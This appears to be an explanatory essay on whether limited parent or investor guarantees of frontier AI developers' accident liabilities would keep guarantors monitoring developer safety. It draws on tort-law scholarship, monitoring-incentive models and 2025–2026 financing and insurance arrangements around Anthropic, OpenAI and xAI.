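# Limited parent-company guarantees for the liabilities of frontier AI developers, and whether partial cover keeps the guarantor monitoring

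## What is a limited guarantee, and why might an AI developer's liabilities need one?

A guarantee is a promise to pay another party's debt if that party fails to pay it. A bank that doubts a small subsidiary's ability to repay a loan will often ask the parent company to guarantee the loan. A limited guarantee covers only part of the debt, which may be a stated sum, a percentage or a particular slice.

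Such a promise could also cover the damages that a frontier AI developer, meaning a company that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models, may come to owe people its systems harm. The guarantor might be a parent company, a large investor or a rich founder. Victims would have a second party to collect from, and the guarantor would have a reason to monitor the developer, which means gathering information about its conduct and using that information to change it. A limit on the guarantee leaves victims with less, but it is less clear whether it also leaves the guarantor with too little reason to monitor.

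### The promise and its parties

Every guarantee involves a debtor, a creditor and a guarantor, and in a bank loan the three usually know each other. When a guarantee covers AI accidents, the debtor is the developer and the creditors are whoever later wins damages in court, so nobody can name them when the guarantor signs. The guarantor therefore has to make the promise to a public body or a trustee on their behalf, or the terms have to let anyone with an unpaid judgment against the developer enforce the guarantee.

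A guarantee depends on the debt it covers. If a court finds that the developer owes nothing, the guarantor owes nothing either, and the guarantor can generally raise the developer's defenses. An indemnity is a separate promise to cover a loss, and it can bind whoever gave it even if the original debt is void. Lenders often ask for both in one document.

The difference between a guarantee and an indemnity matters for AI because the underlying liability is unsettled. *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung, 2024) explains that US law already imposes a general duty of reasonable care on developers. In one of its examples, a company's researchers prompt a model to write a computer worm to test its abilities. The worm escapes the test environment, spreads to millions of machines and does great damage, and the company may have to pay for its poor containment.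 But there is little case law on general-purpose models. Courts may differ on when a developer is liable for a criminal's misuse of its model, and judges sometimes limit liability they consider "enormous" or "indeterminate". A guarantor of court judgments pays only after victims have won all those arguments. Someone who gives an indemnity could owe money sooner, depending on the wording.

Once the guarantor has paid, it has a right of recourse, which entitles it to recover the full amount from the developer. But the guarantor usually pays because the developer cannot, so this right may be worth very little.

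### Three ways to set the limit

Suppose a court orders a developer to pay $30 billion, but the developer can raise only $12 billion. Without a guarantee, the victims would receive $18 billion less than they are owed. The table applies each form of limit to that judgment and to one twice the size. The amounts are illustrative.

| Form of limit | Terms | Guarantor pays on $30 billion | Victims go short by | Guarantor pays on $60 billion |
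|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cap | Up to $10 billion of what the developer leaves unpaid | $10 billion | $8 billion | $10 billion |
| Proportional share | 20 percent of the judgment, with no upper limit | $6 billion | $12 billion | $12 billion |
| Layer | The part of the judgment between $12 billion and $22 billion | $10 billion | $8 billion | $10 billion |

The main difference, shown in the last column, is that a guarantor with a proportional share loses more as the harm grows, while under a cap or a layer its loss stops at $10 billion.

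The cap and the layer give the same result here but different results in smaller cases. Suppose the developer has spent its assets down to $7 billion and a court awards $15 billion. The capped guarantor covers the $8 billion shortfall, and the victims are paid in full. The guarantor with the layer pays only the $3 billion above $12 billion, so $5 billion goes unpaid. A layer that starts above the developer's own assets can therefore leave victims underpaid unless somebody makes the developer keep those assets.

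Recourse can also reduce what victims recover. In the earlier example of a $30 billion judgment and a $10 billion cap, the guarantor pays $10 billion and then claims it back from the developer, while the victims are still owed $20 billion. If the two claims rank equally, the developer's $12 billion pays 40 cents on the dollar. The guarantor gets $4 billion back, and the victims end up $12 billion short instead of $8 billion. Banks commonly avoid this by making the guarantor wait until the lender has been paid in full, and a guarantee for accident victims would need the same clause.

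### Why a parent or investor owes nothing by default

A guarantee may be needed because victims usually cannot sue the developer's owners. A company is a legal person with its own debts, and its shareholders can lose only what they put into their shares. This rule, called limited liability, protects a parent company that owns every share as much as it protects a small shareholder. Courts set it aside only in narrow circumstances, though a parent is still liable for its own wrongs.

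Some creditors get around limited liability by contract. The legal scholar LoPucki pointed out in *The Death of Liability* (1996) that banks routinely refuse to lend to closely held companies unless the owners give personal guarantees. The owners then have unlimited liability to the bank but still have limited liability to anyone the company injures. The bank can require a guarantee before it lends, while the injured person never had a chance to ask for one. Backers of AI companies have also given guarantees to landlords and lenders who asked for them.

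LoPucki also described how companies exploit the rule. A group can put a hazardous business into a subsidiary that owns little. It can also pledge its assets to secured lenders, who then collect ahead of accident victims. LoPucki expected cheap computerized record-keeping to spread such structures until liability became completely ineffective. That forecast was too strong, since large companies still pay large judgments, but the law still treats banks and victims unequally.

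### The judgment-proof problem

A company is judgment-proof when it cannot pay the full damages it owes. Relatively small damages can put a small firm in that position, while a large one gets there only after a catastrophe.

The first result is weak deterrence. Suppose a developer has $12 billion to lose and a 1 percent chance of causing a $100 billion accident, and a $300 million precaution would remove the risk. The precaution is well worth its cost because it prevents $1 billion in expected harm. But the developer can lose only its $12 billion, so its own expected loss is $120 million, and on a narrow view of its interests it skips the precaution. Van der Merwe and colleagues conclude more generally that damages cannot give a company a financial reason to prevent harms larger than its capitalization.

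A guarantee does not change that calculation by itself, because the developer still stands to lose $12 billion at most. The developer will take more care only if the guarantor, now exposed to losses, presses it to buy the precaution or charges it for going without. If the guarantor does not monitor the developer, the guarantee may compensate victims without preventing any harm.

There is decent evidence for the deterrence problem. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, cites studies of environmental liability that found strong signs of it. Trout also notes a complication raised by the economist T. Randolph Beard: a firm that may go bankrupt pays for safety partly with money that its victims would otherwise collect, which makes safety cheaper for the firm and could even lead it to take too much care. But the discount is only as large as the chance of an accident. If that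 chance is 1 percent, the firm saves about a cent on each dollar it spends on safety, so the effect offers no reassurance about rare catastrophes.

The second result is that victims go unpaid. In the 2024 AXRP podcast interview *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil*, Weil, a law professor, said that an accident killing a million people would bankrupt any developer and leave most of the damage unrecoverable. He understood insurance policies to max out at around $10 billion, which would cover about 1,000 deaths at the roughly $10 million per life that US regulators use, although court awards tend to be somewhat lower.

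### Victims cannot watch the developer

Limited guarantees are most familiar in lending, but one difference keeps the lessons of lending from applying directly to AI.

When a guarantee covers 80 percent of a loan, the bank bears the other 20 percent of any loss. This retained share gives the bank a reason to keep checking the borrower. The bank can do so because it chose the borrower, can demand accounts and write conditions into the loan, and can decline to lend again. A smaller guarantee makes the bank more careful, because more of its own money is at risk.

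The future victims of an AI accident also bear whatever loss the guarantee leaves uncovered, but they can't monitor the developer because they don't know they will be victims, have no contract with it and have no right to see its safety tests. Weil (2026) observes in *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* that much of the risk from frontier AI falls on third parties who never agreed to it, so customers' demand for safe products is also a weak check. Cutting the guarantee from $20 billion to $10 billion exposes the victims to another $10 billion of loss without making anyone monitor more closely, and if anything it makes the guarantor monitor less.

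Limiting a loan guarantee can increase monitoring because it gives the lender a stake in the loan, but limiting a guarantee of accident liability can only reduce monitoring. Findings about banks that keep part of a loan's risk therefore do not show how a guarantor behaves when its own loss is capped.

For losses above an AI developer's own assets and insurance, the guarantor may be the only party with both money at stake and some prospect of influence. Shareholders can lose their investment, but limited liability protects them from further losses once the developer cannot pay, which is where the judgment-proof problem begins. Secured lenders rely on their collateral. Insurers may monitor the developer closely if it has bought cover for the harm in question, but only for losses up to their policy limits.

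### Could the developers pay?

How much a guarantee would achieve depends partly on how judgment-proof the developers are, and the two scholars who have written most directly on this disagree. Weil treats the problem as central, arguing that the largest harms AI might cause greatly exceed an AI company's liquidation value, and that the part of a judgment above that value has no deterrent effect.

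Trout, who works for an AI insurance firm, tried to check this point by testing whether each developer could pay an unexpected liability of about $20 billion. That figure is Trout's estimate of the most that commercial insurers could cover for one company, not a forecast of what an accident would cost. The estimate is based on the largest single policies, which run to the low billions, and the fact that a few companies hold several.

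On mid-2025 figures, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon easily passed the test, with annual revenues in the hundreds of billions of dollars. Most start-ups looked likely to fail it because their value lay in algorithms, brands and staff, and much of that value disappears when a company collapses. Anthropic, then valued at around $60 billion with perhaps $2 billion in annualized revenue, was a possible exception because it might raise more money. OpenAI, valued at $300 billion, probably lacked the cash but might also have raised it from investors, unless they panicked and sold. Trout judged xAI considerably safer, partly because it had a supercomputer and partly because it had the backing of Elon Musk, then worth about $374 billion.

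That last judgment doesn't account for limited liability. Musk's fortune is available to cover damages from xAI's accidents only if he chooses to pay or has promised to. Large groups raise the same issue, because a parent's assets can be used to pay damages if it trains and releases a model itself, but may be out of reach if a separate subsidiary does the work.

The start-up figures are out of date. When Anthropic filed to go public in October 2026, it held $122 billion in cash and short-term investments according to *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (Tully, 2026), or $131 billion according to *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026). The November share sale raised $81.3 billion according to *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (CBS News, 2026), or more than $100 billion according to *OpenAI expects $45bn cash burn, says ‘enterprise run rate doubled’* (Dina,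 2026). Some of that money may have gone to existing shareholders, because Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) also provided for them to sell shares. Even on the lower cash figure, $20 billion is about a sixth of what Anthropic had before the sale, so the company now passes Trout's test.

It has also signed $630 billion of computing contracts, by Tully's count, and cannot cancel 70 percent of them. Mowshowitz puts the commitments at roughly $800 billion. While business is good, these are running costs, but if the company failed, suppliers with broken contracts would claim against the same assets as the accident victims.

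OpenAI's finances are less secure. According to The Information's *OpenAI Expects Cash Burn to Surge to $45 Billion This Year* (2026), the company is on course to spend $45 billion more than it takes in during 2026, and another $40 billion in 2027. At the 2026 rate, $20 billion would last a little over five months. Dina reports that OpenAI had an operating loss of about $13.5 billion last quarter, including pay in shares, and has no rating from the major credit agencies, which makes borrowing expensive. These figures don't show how much cash OpenAI has, so they don't prove that it would fail the test.

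It does weaken the idea that OpenAI could raise the money when the bill arrived. Investors were still funding the company, which reportedly raised $11 billion in early November (Deutscher, 2026, *OpenAI reportedly raises $11B in new funding at $1.25T valuation*). But according to *OpenAI Is Hitting Serious Financial Trouble* (Landymore, 2026), it had cut the target for its funding round from $30 billion to $20 billion and was still struggling to reach it in December. The lower target is the size of Trout's hypothetical liability, and OpenAI was trying to raise that much in a weak market without having had a major accident. After one, raising the money would presumably be harder.

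xAI now belongs to SpaceX, which raised $75 billion in a share sale in June. Whether victims could reach that money would again depend on which company in the group was liable and what the others had promised.

### How much would it matter if they could not?

Trout and Weil differ more in emphasis than on facts. A company can survive a $20 billion judgment and still be judgment-proof against a $500 billion one, and Weil worries about the larger one. No guarantee would cover the most extreme losses. Weil cites an estimate that COVID-19 cost the United States $16 trillion, and says that no private pool of capital could cover such a sum. Weil still favors covering smaller losses because some of the same precautions, such as security against model theft and stronger containment during testing, reduce both ordinary accidents and catastrophes. Weil's example is a July 2026 breach involving OpenAI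 and the AI company Hugging Face, which revealed weakened safeguards and failed containment, failures that a far worse accident would also involve.

Trout's deeper objection is that having money to pay damages is not what chiefly drives these companies. Trout thinks Sam Altman of OpenAI and Musk would not act much differently if their companies had to keep $20 billion, or even $80 billion, in cash in case of an accident. This conclusion surprised Trout, whose earlier work had treated judgment-proofness as the main problem. The standard model assumes that a firm cares only about its current assets. It leaves out competition, as well as the future profits that give a promising company a strong reason to stay in business.

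Trout's alternative account is mostly about competition. In 2025 investors valued OpenAI at about 75 times its last annual revenue and xAI at about 800 times, which makes sense only if they expect a few winners to take an enormous market. Developers competing for that market have good reason to fix faults that annoy customers, but less reason to research rare catastrophes, because that research costs money up front, gives them no such edge and also helps their rivals. Trout cites reports of rushed safety evaluations and a survey in which 70 percent of machine learning experts wanted safety research to have higher priority. Young companies with confident founders may also underestimate the danger.

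Much of this is persuasive, but the thought experiment about cash is weaker than it seems, because Altman and Musk were running companies that already had far more than $20 billion to lose. The answer is less obvious for a thinly funded start-up or a subsidiary with $50 million in the bank.

Still, if Trout is right that racing and overconfidence are the main problems, a guarantee will do little for safety unless the guarantor is willing and able to slow the developer down. A parent or investor may be poorly suited to do this, since it owns shares in the developer and hopes to profit from the same race.

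## Who stands behind the leading AI developers today, and for which debts?

The backers of the leading AI developers have promised tens of billions of dollars to the lenders and landlords who supply chips and data centers. None of the publicly disclosed promises covers damages owed to people an AI system harms. Still, an accident could cost some backers a great deal, which gives them a reason to monitor the developers.

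### Developers inside larger companies

Google DeepMind and Meta's AI division need a guarantee least. Google DeepMind is part of Google, the main business of the holding company Alphabet, and Meta's AI researchers work for the company that runs Facebook and Instagram. People harmed by a model that Google or Meta released under its own name could sue that company directly, so a guarantee would matter only if the work moved into a thinly funded subsidiary.

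xAI is harder to judge. Trout thought it could pay for an accident partly because it had a supercomputer, but SpaceX, which bought xAI in February 2026, now rents out computing capacity there. According to Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, an analysis of company filings, Anthropic pays SpaceX $1.25 billion a month under a contract that runs through May 2029, though either side can cancel on 90 days' notice. A group like SpaceX can choose which of its companies owns the machines and collects the rent, so victims of an xAI model may not be able to count on either.

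### What investors in OpenAI and Anthropic have promised

A nonprofit, the OpenAI Foundation, controls OpenAI by appointing its board. But most of the foundation's wealth consists of OpenAI shares, so its guarantee would lose its value just when victims needed it. Microsoft has far more assets to back a guarantee. It held about 27 percent of OpenAI after OpenAI's October 2025 reorganization, though later funding rounds have probably reduced that share. It is also OpenAI's largest supplier of computing power and, according to Cape Fear Advisors, received close to half of the $34 billion OpenAI spent in 2025. Neither its shareholding nor its role as a supplier makes Microsoft liable for OpenAI's debts.

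Anthropic has no parent either. According to the prospectus it filed before selling shares to the public, its seven founders control 50.1 percent of the general shareholder vote through a single special share with no claim on profits. Its strategic partners mostly hold non-voting shares.

Amazon and Google are two of the largest of these partners, and both have promised Anthropic money. Cape Fear Advisors report that Amazon invested $8 billion between 2023 and 2025 through notes that convert into non-voting shares. Amazon also has an option to invest up to $5 billion more. It offers Anthropic a credit facility that opens in steps as Amazon delivers computing capacity and expires 30 months after Anthropic's stock market listing, or in May 2029. Rijo (2026) reports in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* that the contracts filed with the prospectus cap Amazon's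 stake at 12 percent and let Google make $30 billion of its funding depend on Anthropic's revenue.

These promises would do little for accident victims. The money goes to Anthropic while its business grows, and a serious accident could stop that growth. If Anthropic went bankrupt, US law would generally prevent its trustee from enforcing an unfulfilled promise to lend it money or buy its shares.

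The investors do have a lot to lose through their shares. Anthropic's share offering valued the company at $1.5 trillion (Oreskovic, 2026, *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 per share*). A 12 percent holding would be worth $180 billion at that price, and its owner could lose all of it in a catastrophe.

The offering closed on November 20, 2026. Anthropic (2026) reported that investors paid about $93.5 billion for the publicly offered shares, with $91.6 billion going to the company and the rest to existing shareholders. The earlier figure of $81.3 billion left out 147 million shares that the banks later bought under an option. Seven companies, including Google, Broadcom, Microsoft and Nvidia, bought another $26 billion of non-voting shares in a private sale. Altogether, Anthropic received about $117.6 billion before fees.

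The sale proceeds would bring the $122 billion that Tully counted beforehand to roughly $240 billion, less fees and whatever Anthropic has spent since. That is 12 times the liability in Trout's test. A $10 billion guarantee would add only about 4 percent to that sum, before counting any competing claims from suppliers.

### Broadcom's support for Anthropic's chips

The closest thing to a parent guarantee for Anthropic comes from Broadcom, which makes AI chips with Google. In the first of two large financings in 2026, a special-purpose company borrowed about $35 billion and bought Google's tensor processing units, which Anthropic uses to run its models. The company leases the chips to Anthropic and relies on the rent to repay its lenders. Broadcom guarantees most of this debt, which the special-purpose company owes rather than Anthropic.

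Published figures for this guarantee differ. While the investment firms Apollo and Blackstone were still arranging the loans, Semafor reported a total of about $36 billion, with $31 billion supported by Broadcom and the other $4.6 billion backed only by Anthropic's credit. Cape Fear Advisors later worked from the companies' filings and found about $35 billion of debt, with a $29 billion guarantee. The later figures are the better guide, and the two sets most likely differ because the terms changed before the deal closed. On the later figures, Broadcom covers about 83 percent of the debt and leaves $6 billion uncovered.

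The lenders' incentives here differ from those under an ordinary 83 percent guarantee of a bank loan, where each lender keeps a share of the loss on its own loan. The covered and uncovered loans carry different interest rates, which suggests that the covered lenders keep no share of the loss while the uncovered lenders bear all of theirs. Only the uncovered lenders therefore have much reason to study Anthropic, since the covered lenders depend mainly on Broadcom.

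The interest rates support that reading. Semafor put the rate on the covered loans at 4.75 to 5 percent, close to what Broadcom pays on its own debt. It put the rate under discussion for the uncovered loans at 8.75 to 9 percent. At the higher rate, interest on $29 billion would be roughly $1.2 billion more a year. That probably overstates what the guarantee saves, because the uncovered lenders may also have to wait until the covered lenders are repaid.

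Broadcom would normally have to pay if the special-purpose company missed a loan payment and failed to make it up. That could happen if Anthropic stopped paying rent and the special-purpose company could not find another customer for the chips.

Broadcom made a different promise in the second financing, a $63 billion deal announced on October 26, 2026. Another special-purpose company will buy Broadcom's chips and networking equipment and lease them to Anthropic, with deliveries starting in 2027. According to Broadcom's *Bank of America, Blackstone, Citi and Morgan Stanley Announce Landmark $63 Billion* (2026), three banks are arranging first-lien loans, which have the first claim on the equipment. Blackstone has committed to provide second-lien loans, which have the next claim. Broadcom provides "residual value support" equal to the first-lien loans.

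Residual value support is usually a promise that leased equipment will still be worth a certain amount when the lease ends or fails. If Broadcom had promised $40 billion and the chips sold for $25 billion, it would pay the $15 billion difference. Such a promise can cost the guarantor money when chip prices fall, even if its customer has behaved well. Broadcom did not disclose in its announcement how large the first-lien loans are or exactly what would trigger a payment.

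Broadcom has also agreed to lend Anthropic up to $42 billion directly, through notes that could cover about a third of Anthropic's $125.2 billion commitment to a five-year chip lease, according to KSL's *Exclusive-Broadcom to lend Anthropic up to $42 billion to lease its chips*. Rijo explains that the notes can only replace rent that an Anthropic subsidiary owes Broadcom, and that Broadcom never hands over cash. The $42 billion could therefore never pay a court judgment. Interest accrues at 9 percent a year, or 13 percent on notes issued while Anthropic is in breach, and Broadcom adds it to the debt.

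Broadcom supports only part of the $63 billion, and the notes and the second financing may relate to some of the same chips, so the sum of the $29 billion, $42 billion and $63 billion does not measure what Broadcom could lose.

### Google's and Nvidia's guarantees

Google has made similar promises for companies that build data centers. In deals announced in August and September 2025, it agreed to guarantee up to $3.2 billion of lease payments to TeraWulf and $1.4 billion to Cipher, two bitcoin miners that moved into AI, from their tenant Fluidstack, a cloud computing company. In return, Google received rights to buy shares in both miners. If Fluidstack stopped paying, Google would pay towards the rent, which would help the miners repay their lenders. According to Semafor, without Google's support the miners could have borrowed only at very high rates, if at all.

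Nvidia, the largest maker of AI chips, has also guaranteed rent. It disclosed in its quarterly report of November 2025 that it had backed an unnamed partner's lease for up to $860 million, and that the partner had put $470 million in escrow to reduce Nvidia's risk. In September 2025, Nvidia promised to buy cloud capacity that the data-center company CoreWeave could not sell, under an order initially worth $6.3 billion. This is a purchase commitment, but it serves a similar purpose by assuring CoreWeave's lenders of some income.

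Google, Nvidia and Broadcom gain business from the construction they support. Their guarantees have named beneficiaries and fixed payment schedules, and somebody else can use the equipment or buildings after a default. A guarantor can therefore estimate its likely loss fairly well. Damages from an AI accident have no schedule and leave nothing to resell, which may help explain why companies willing to guarantee billions in rent have made no public offer to cover such damages.

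### What would happen after an accident?

Suppose a court orders Anthropic to pay $500 billion after a catastrophe. Anthropic can't pay, and it stops paying rent on the chips in the first Broadcom financing. The special-purpose company still owes $35 billion and sells the chips for $12 billion. If the covered lenders are repaid first, they receive that $12 billion, and Broadcom pays them the remaining $17 billion they are owed. The uncovered lenders lose $6 billion, and the victims of the catastrophe receive nothing from Broadcom.

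The special-purpose company could also compete with victims by claiming unpaid rent from Anthropic, and Broadcom could probably take over some of that claim after paying the lenders. KSL reports that in April 2026 Anthropic put cash into a restricted account for Broadcom's benefit, which probably puts Broadcom ahead of victims for that money. KSL also reports that certain defaults could hurt victims by making a large part of Anthropic's lease payments due at once and restricting its use of the $42 billion loan.

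Broadcom could lose up to $29 billion on the first financing alone, so it has a stake in Anthropic's safety even though it has promised nothing to accident victims. If only the size of the loss mattered, Broadcom would have a strong reason to monitor how Anthropic prevents catastrophes.

But Broadcom owes money under the guarantee when Anthropic stops paying rent, which could happen for reasons unrelated to safety. Customers might move to a cheaper model, or investors might lose interest in AI. Those events are surely more likely than a $500 billion accident, so Broadcom has more reason to study Anthropic's sales than its containment of dangerous models. An accident that killed 1,000 people and cost Anthropic $10 billion would probably cost Broadcom nothing under the guarantee, because Anthropic could pay both the damages and the rent.

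Broadcom also profits when Anthropic expands. KSL reports that Anthropic should become the largest customer of Broadcom's computing-chip business in 2027, and Broadcom projects about $115 billion in AI chip revenue for that fiscal year. If Anthropic delayed a model for safety reasons and so needed fewer chips, Broadcom could lose sales immediately, while its chance of a future loss would fall only slightly. Anthropic acknowledged in its prospectus that Broadcom's roles as supplier and financier create potential conflicts of interest, though its stated concern was access to computing power.

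### How much insurance do the developers have?

Insurance could pay victims directly, but developers appear to have bought little of it. According to *Insurers balk at paying out huge settlements for claims against AI firms*, people familiar with OpenAI's policy said it covered up to $300 million for emerging AI risks, though another person put the figure much lower. Even $300 million is only 1.5 percent of the $20 billion that Trout thought commercial insurers could provide.

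Kevin Kalinich, who leads cyber risk work at the insurance broker Aon, said that insurers did not yet have enough capacity for companies that supply AI models. They mainly fear a single mistake that harms many customers at once. An insurer can normally pay the few policyholders who have accidents with premiums from the many who don't, but this fails if the same faulty model causes losses for thousands of them at the same time.

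Some insurers are also withdrawing from smaller AI risks. In January 2026 Verisk, a company that writes standard policy wording for US insurers, introduced optional clauses that exclude harm caused by generative AI from general business liability cover. An insurer that adopts them can still sell separate AI cover, but a business can no longer assume that its ordinary policy covers such harm.

Anthropic gave prospective shareholders a similar warning about its own position. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Catastrophic AI Losses Could Exceed Insurance Capacity* (2026), it said that a single insurer, or even the whole industry, may lack the capacity or expertise to cover a catastrophic AI incident. Zeballos-Roig's *Anthropic warns its insurance may not cover a 'catastrophic AI-related incident'* quotes the company as adding that its current policies "may not provide sufficient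 coverage". The warning shows that Anthropic is not relying on insurance to pay for such an incident, but not that it expects one, because companies have a legal incentive to list every risk in a prospectus.

Anthropic agreed in 2025 to pay $1.5 billion to settle a lawsuit over its downloading of pirated books. Its insurers did not cover the full amount of even this much smaller claim, according to *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big* (Sellers, 2026). Anthropic could easily afford the rest. But insurers have priced copyright claims for decades, and cover for a new kind of AI accident is likely to be harder to get.

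Sellers also reports that Anthropic disclosed uncapped indemnities. AI companies often give business customers such indemnities against copyright claims. They protect the customers but add to the developer's debts, so they could leave less money to pay everyone else after a large accident.

With so little insurance available, developers have to pay most claims themselves. According to press reports, OpenAI and Anthropic have considered using investors' money to settle lawsuits. This is a form of self-insurance, in which a company sets aside funds it has already raised. That money belongs to the company, so creditors could claim it anyway. Setting it aside could make payment more certain, especially if a trustee held it for victims, but the investors would not have to add more once it ran out.

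## How large must a guarantor's stake be to keep it monitoring?

A guarantor has a financial reason to monitor a developer if monitoring saves it more than it costs. The expected saving is the amount the guarantor would lose in an accident (its stake) multiplied by how much monitoring reduces the chance of one. A $10 billion cap can make some monitoring worthwhile, but it gives the guarantor little reason to spend as much on monitoring as the risk of a catastrophe would justify, and no reason to limit the damage once its payment has reached the cap.

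### The monitoring condition

*Financial Intermediation, Loanable Funds, and the Real Sector* (Holmstrom and Tirole, 1997) derives the minimum stake a lender needs to keep monitoring a firm it finances. In the model, an entrepreneur can run a project properly or neglect it for private benefit, and neglect makes failure more likely. A lender can pay to prevent the worst kind of neglect, but nobody else can verify that it has done so, so it will pay only if it has enough to gain from the project's success.

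The same reasoning applies to a guarantor, which loses money in a failure instead of gaining it in a success. Let p₀ be the yearly chance of an accident without monitoring, p₁ the chance with it, c the yearly cost of monitoring and S the guarantor's stake. Without monitoring, the guarantor expects to lose p₀ × S a year. With monitoring, it expects to lose p₁ × S and also pays c. Monitoring is worthwhile when

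(p₀ − p₁) × S ≥ c, or equivalently S ≥ c ÷ (p₀ − p₁).

A guarantor's stake includes only money that depends on whether an accident happens. A fixed fee gives the guarantor no reason to monitor, because it earns the fee either way. Holmstrom and Tirole make a similar point about lenders, whose incentive comes from the return they get if the project succeeds rather than the capital they put in. Placing $10 billion in escrow likewise makes payment more certain but does not increase the stake of a guarantor that would have paid anyway.

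Under a limited guarantee, the stake depends on the size of the accident. If the damages are L, the developer's assets are A, the guarantor covers a share s of the shortfall and the cap is K, then

guarantor's payment = the smaller of K and s × (L − A),

and the guarantor pays nothing if the developer can cover the damages itself. In the earlier example of a $30 billion judgment, the guarantor with a $10 billion cap therefore has a stake of $10 billion.

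### A $10 billion cap and a $1 trillion accident

In an invented example, monitoring costs $50 million a year and cuts the yearly chance of a large accident from 1 percent to 0.5 percent. The minimum stake is then $50 million divided by 0.005, or $10 billion. A guarantor with a $10 billion cap would break even on monitoring, while one with a $5 billion cap would lose $25 million a year by doing it.

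If the accident would cost society $1 trillion, the same monitoring prevents $5 billion of expected harm a year. The capped guarantor still saves only $50 million, so it will spend no more than that. If the cost of monitoring rose to $60 million, the guarantor would stop, even though the benefit to society would be more than 80 times the cost.

A guarantor also chooses how closely to monitor. Suppose each additional $50 million a year spent on monitoring halves the remaining chance of an accident. The first halving removes half a percentage point of risk and the second removes a quarter of a point, so each halving requires twice the stake of the one before to justify its cost. The table shows where guarantors with different stakes would stop adding monitoring.

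| Stake in the accident | Yearly spending on monitoring | Remaining yearly chance of an accident |
|---|---|---|
| $5 billion | Nothing | 1 in 100 |
| $10 billion | $50 million | 1 in 200 |
| $40 billion | $150 million | 1 in 800 |
| $160 billion | $250 million | 1 in 3,200 |
| $1 trillion, the full harm | $350 million | 1 in 12,800 |

A guarantor with a $10 billion stake spends a seventh of what the full harm would justify on monitoring, which leaves the accident 64 times as likely as it would be with full spending. Spending the other $300 million a year would prevent about $4.9 billion of expected harm. Real monitoring probably gets more expensive as the easy problems run out, which would narrow the gap, but a guarantor with a small stake would still stop too early.

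The cap has to be higher if an accident may not lead to a payment. If victims could win an enforceable judgment after only one in four large accidents, the cap would have to be $40 billion to justify spending the first $50 million on monitoring. The guarantor's wealth also limits its stake, since a company worth $4 billion that signs a $10 billion guarantee can lose only $4 billion.

Some backers already have far more at stake than a guarantee would add. In the example, an investor with $180 billion of Anthropic shares would gain from spending up to $900 million a year on monitoring, though it would also gain from fast development. A $10 billion guarantee would raise that spending limit by only $50 million, so a guarantee of this size makes the most difference to a backer that owns little of the developer.

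### How the liability rule changes the stake

The example assumes that the guarantor pays after every accident, as it would if the developer were strictly liable for all the harm it caused. Under a negligence rule, the developer pays only if it failed to take proper care. *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) compares how the two rules affect a judgment-proof firm.

In Shavell's model, care takes money or effort and lowers the chance of a loss of fixed size. Under strict liability, a firm with very few assets takes no care, and a firm with more assets takes gradually more. Under negligence, a firm starts taking full proper care while its assets are still smaller than the possible harm, because proper care frees it from liability, whereas under strict liability care only makes a payment less likely.

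A guarantor could benefit in the same way. If $50 million of monitoring brings the developer up to the legal standard, the guarantor's risk of paying falls from 1 percent to zero, even though the risk of an accident falls only to 0.5 percent. The stake needed to keep it monitoring therefore falls from $10 billion to $5 billion. But victims of the remaining accidents would receive nothing from the developer or the guarantor.

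This advantage depends on everyone knowing what proper care is. Courts have barely begun to define it for frontier AI. If a guarantor fears that a court may find a careful developer negligent, it again expects to pay after some accidents it tried to prevent. A guarantor also has no reason to push the developer beyond the standard, so a weak standard would lead to weak monitoring.

### Preventing accidents and limiting their size

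A developer can reduce the harm from a computer worm by strengthening the test environment, so that the worm is less likely to escape, and by preparing a way to disable it, so that an escape damages thousands of machines instead of millions.

Shavell assumes a loss of fixed size, and Holmstrom and Tirole assume a project that either succeeds or fails, so their models apply to preventing the escape but not to containing the damage afterwards. The payment formula can cover containment. The next table shows what a guarantor would pay under four kinds of guarantee, all for a developer with $12 billion. The 10 percent share applies only to damages the developer cannot pay. Amounts are in billions of dollars.

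| Total damages | Whole shortfall, capped at 10 | 10 percent of shortfall, no cap | 10 percent of shortfall, capped at 10 | Layer from 100 to 110 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 8 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0 |
| 50 | 10 | 3.8 | 3.8 | 0 |
| 100 | 10 | 8.8 | 8.8 | 0 |
| 200 | 10 | 18.8 | 10 | 10 |
| 1,000 | 10 | 98.8 | 10 | 10 |

A guarantor that covers the whole shortfall up to $10 billion saves nothing when a $200 billion loss is halved, because it pays $10 billion either way. A guarantor with an uncapped 10 percent share saves $10 billion. In a small accident, the capped guarantor saves more. If damages fall from $20 billion to $10 billion, it saves $8 billion, while the guarantor with a 10 percent share saves $0.8 billion.

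The capped guarantor therefore has a strong financial reason to contain damage between $12 billion and $22 billion, where each extra dollar of harm costs it a dollar, but none above $22 billion. Shareholders with limited liability similarly have no financial reason to contain damage beyond the value of their shares.

A capped guarantor may favor changes that make accidents rarer but much worse. Suppose a developer moves all its customers onto a single, more heavily tested model. The yearly chance of an accident falls from 1 percent to 0.5 percent, but a fault now affects every customer at once, so the damages rise from $100 billion to $1 trillion. Expected harm rises from $1 billion to $5 billion a year, yet a guarantor whose liability is capped at $10 billion would expect to pay $50 million a year less. A guarantor with an uncapped 10 percent share would expect to pay $400 million a year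 more and would object.

An uncapped share still has a limit in practice, because the guarantor can run out of money. A guarantor with $40 billion and a 10 percent share runs out when damages reach $412 billion, and any further damages cost it nothing.

Combining a share with a cap is a compromise. A guarantor that pays 10 percent of the shortfall, up to $10 billion, has some reason to limit the damage until it reaches $112 billion, compared with $22 billion under the ordinary cap. Its maximum loss is the same, but it would pay only a tenth as much for a $20 billion accident. This is probably a good trade if the main concern is catastrophe, although saving 10 cents for each dollar of harm prevented may not justify an expensive emergency plan.

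### Moving the layer

Starting the cover at a higher level also changes which accidents matter to the guarantor. A guarantor that covers losses between $100 billion and $110 billion pays nothing for a $50 billion accident. It saves its full $10 billion if the developer limits what would have been a $200 billion accident to less than $100 billion. The same reduction would save nothing for a guarantor whose cap is used up once losses reach $22 billion.

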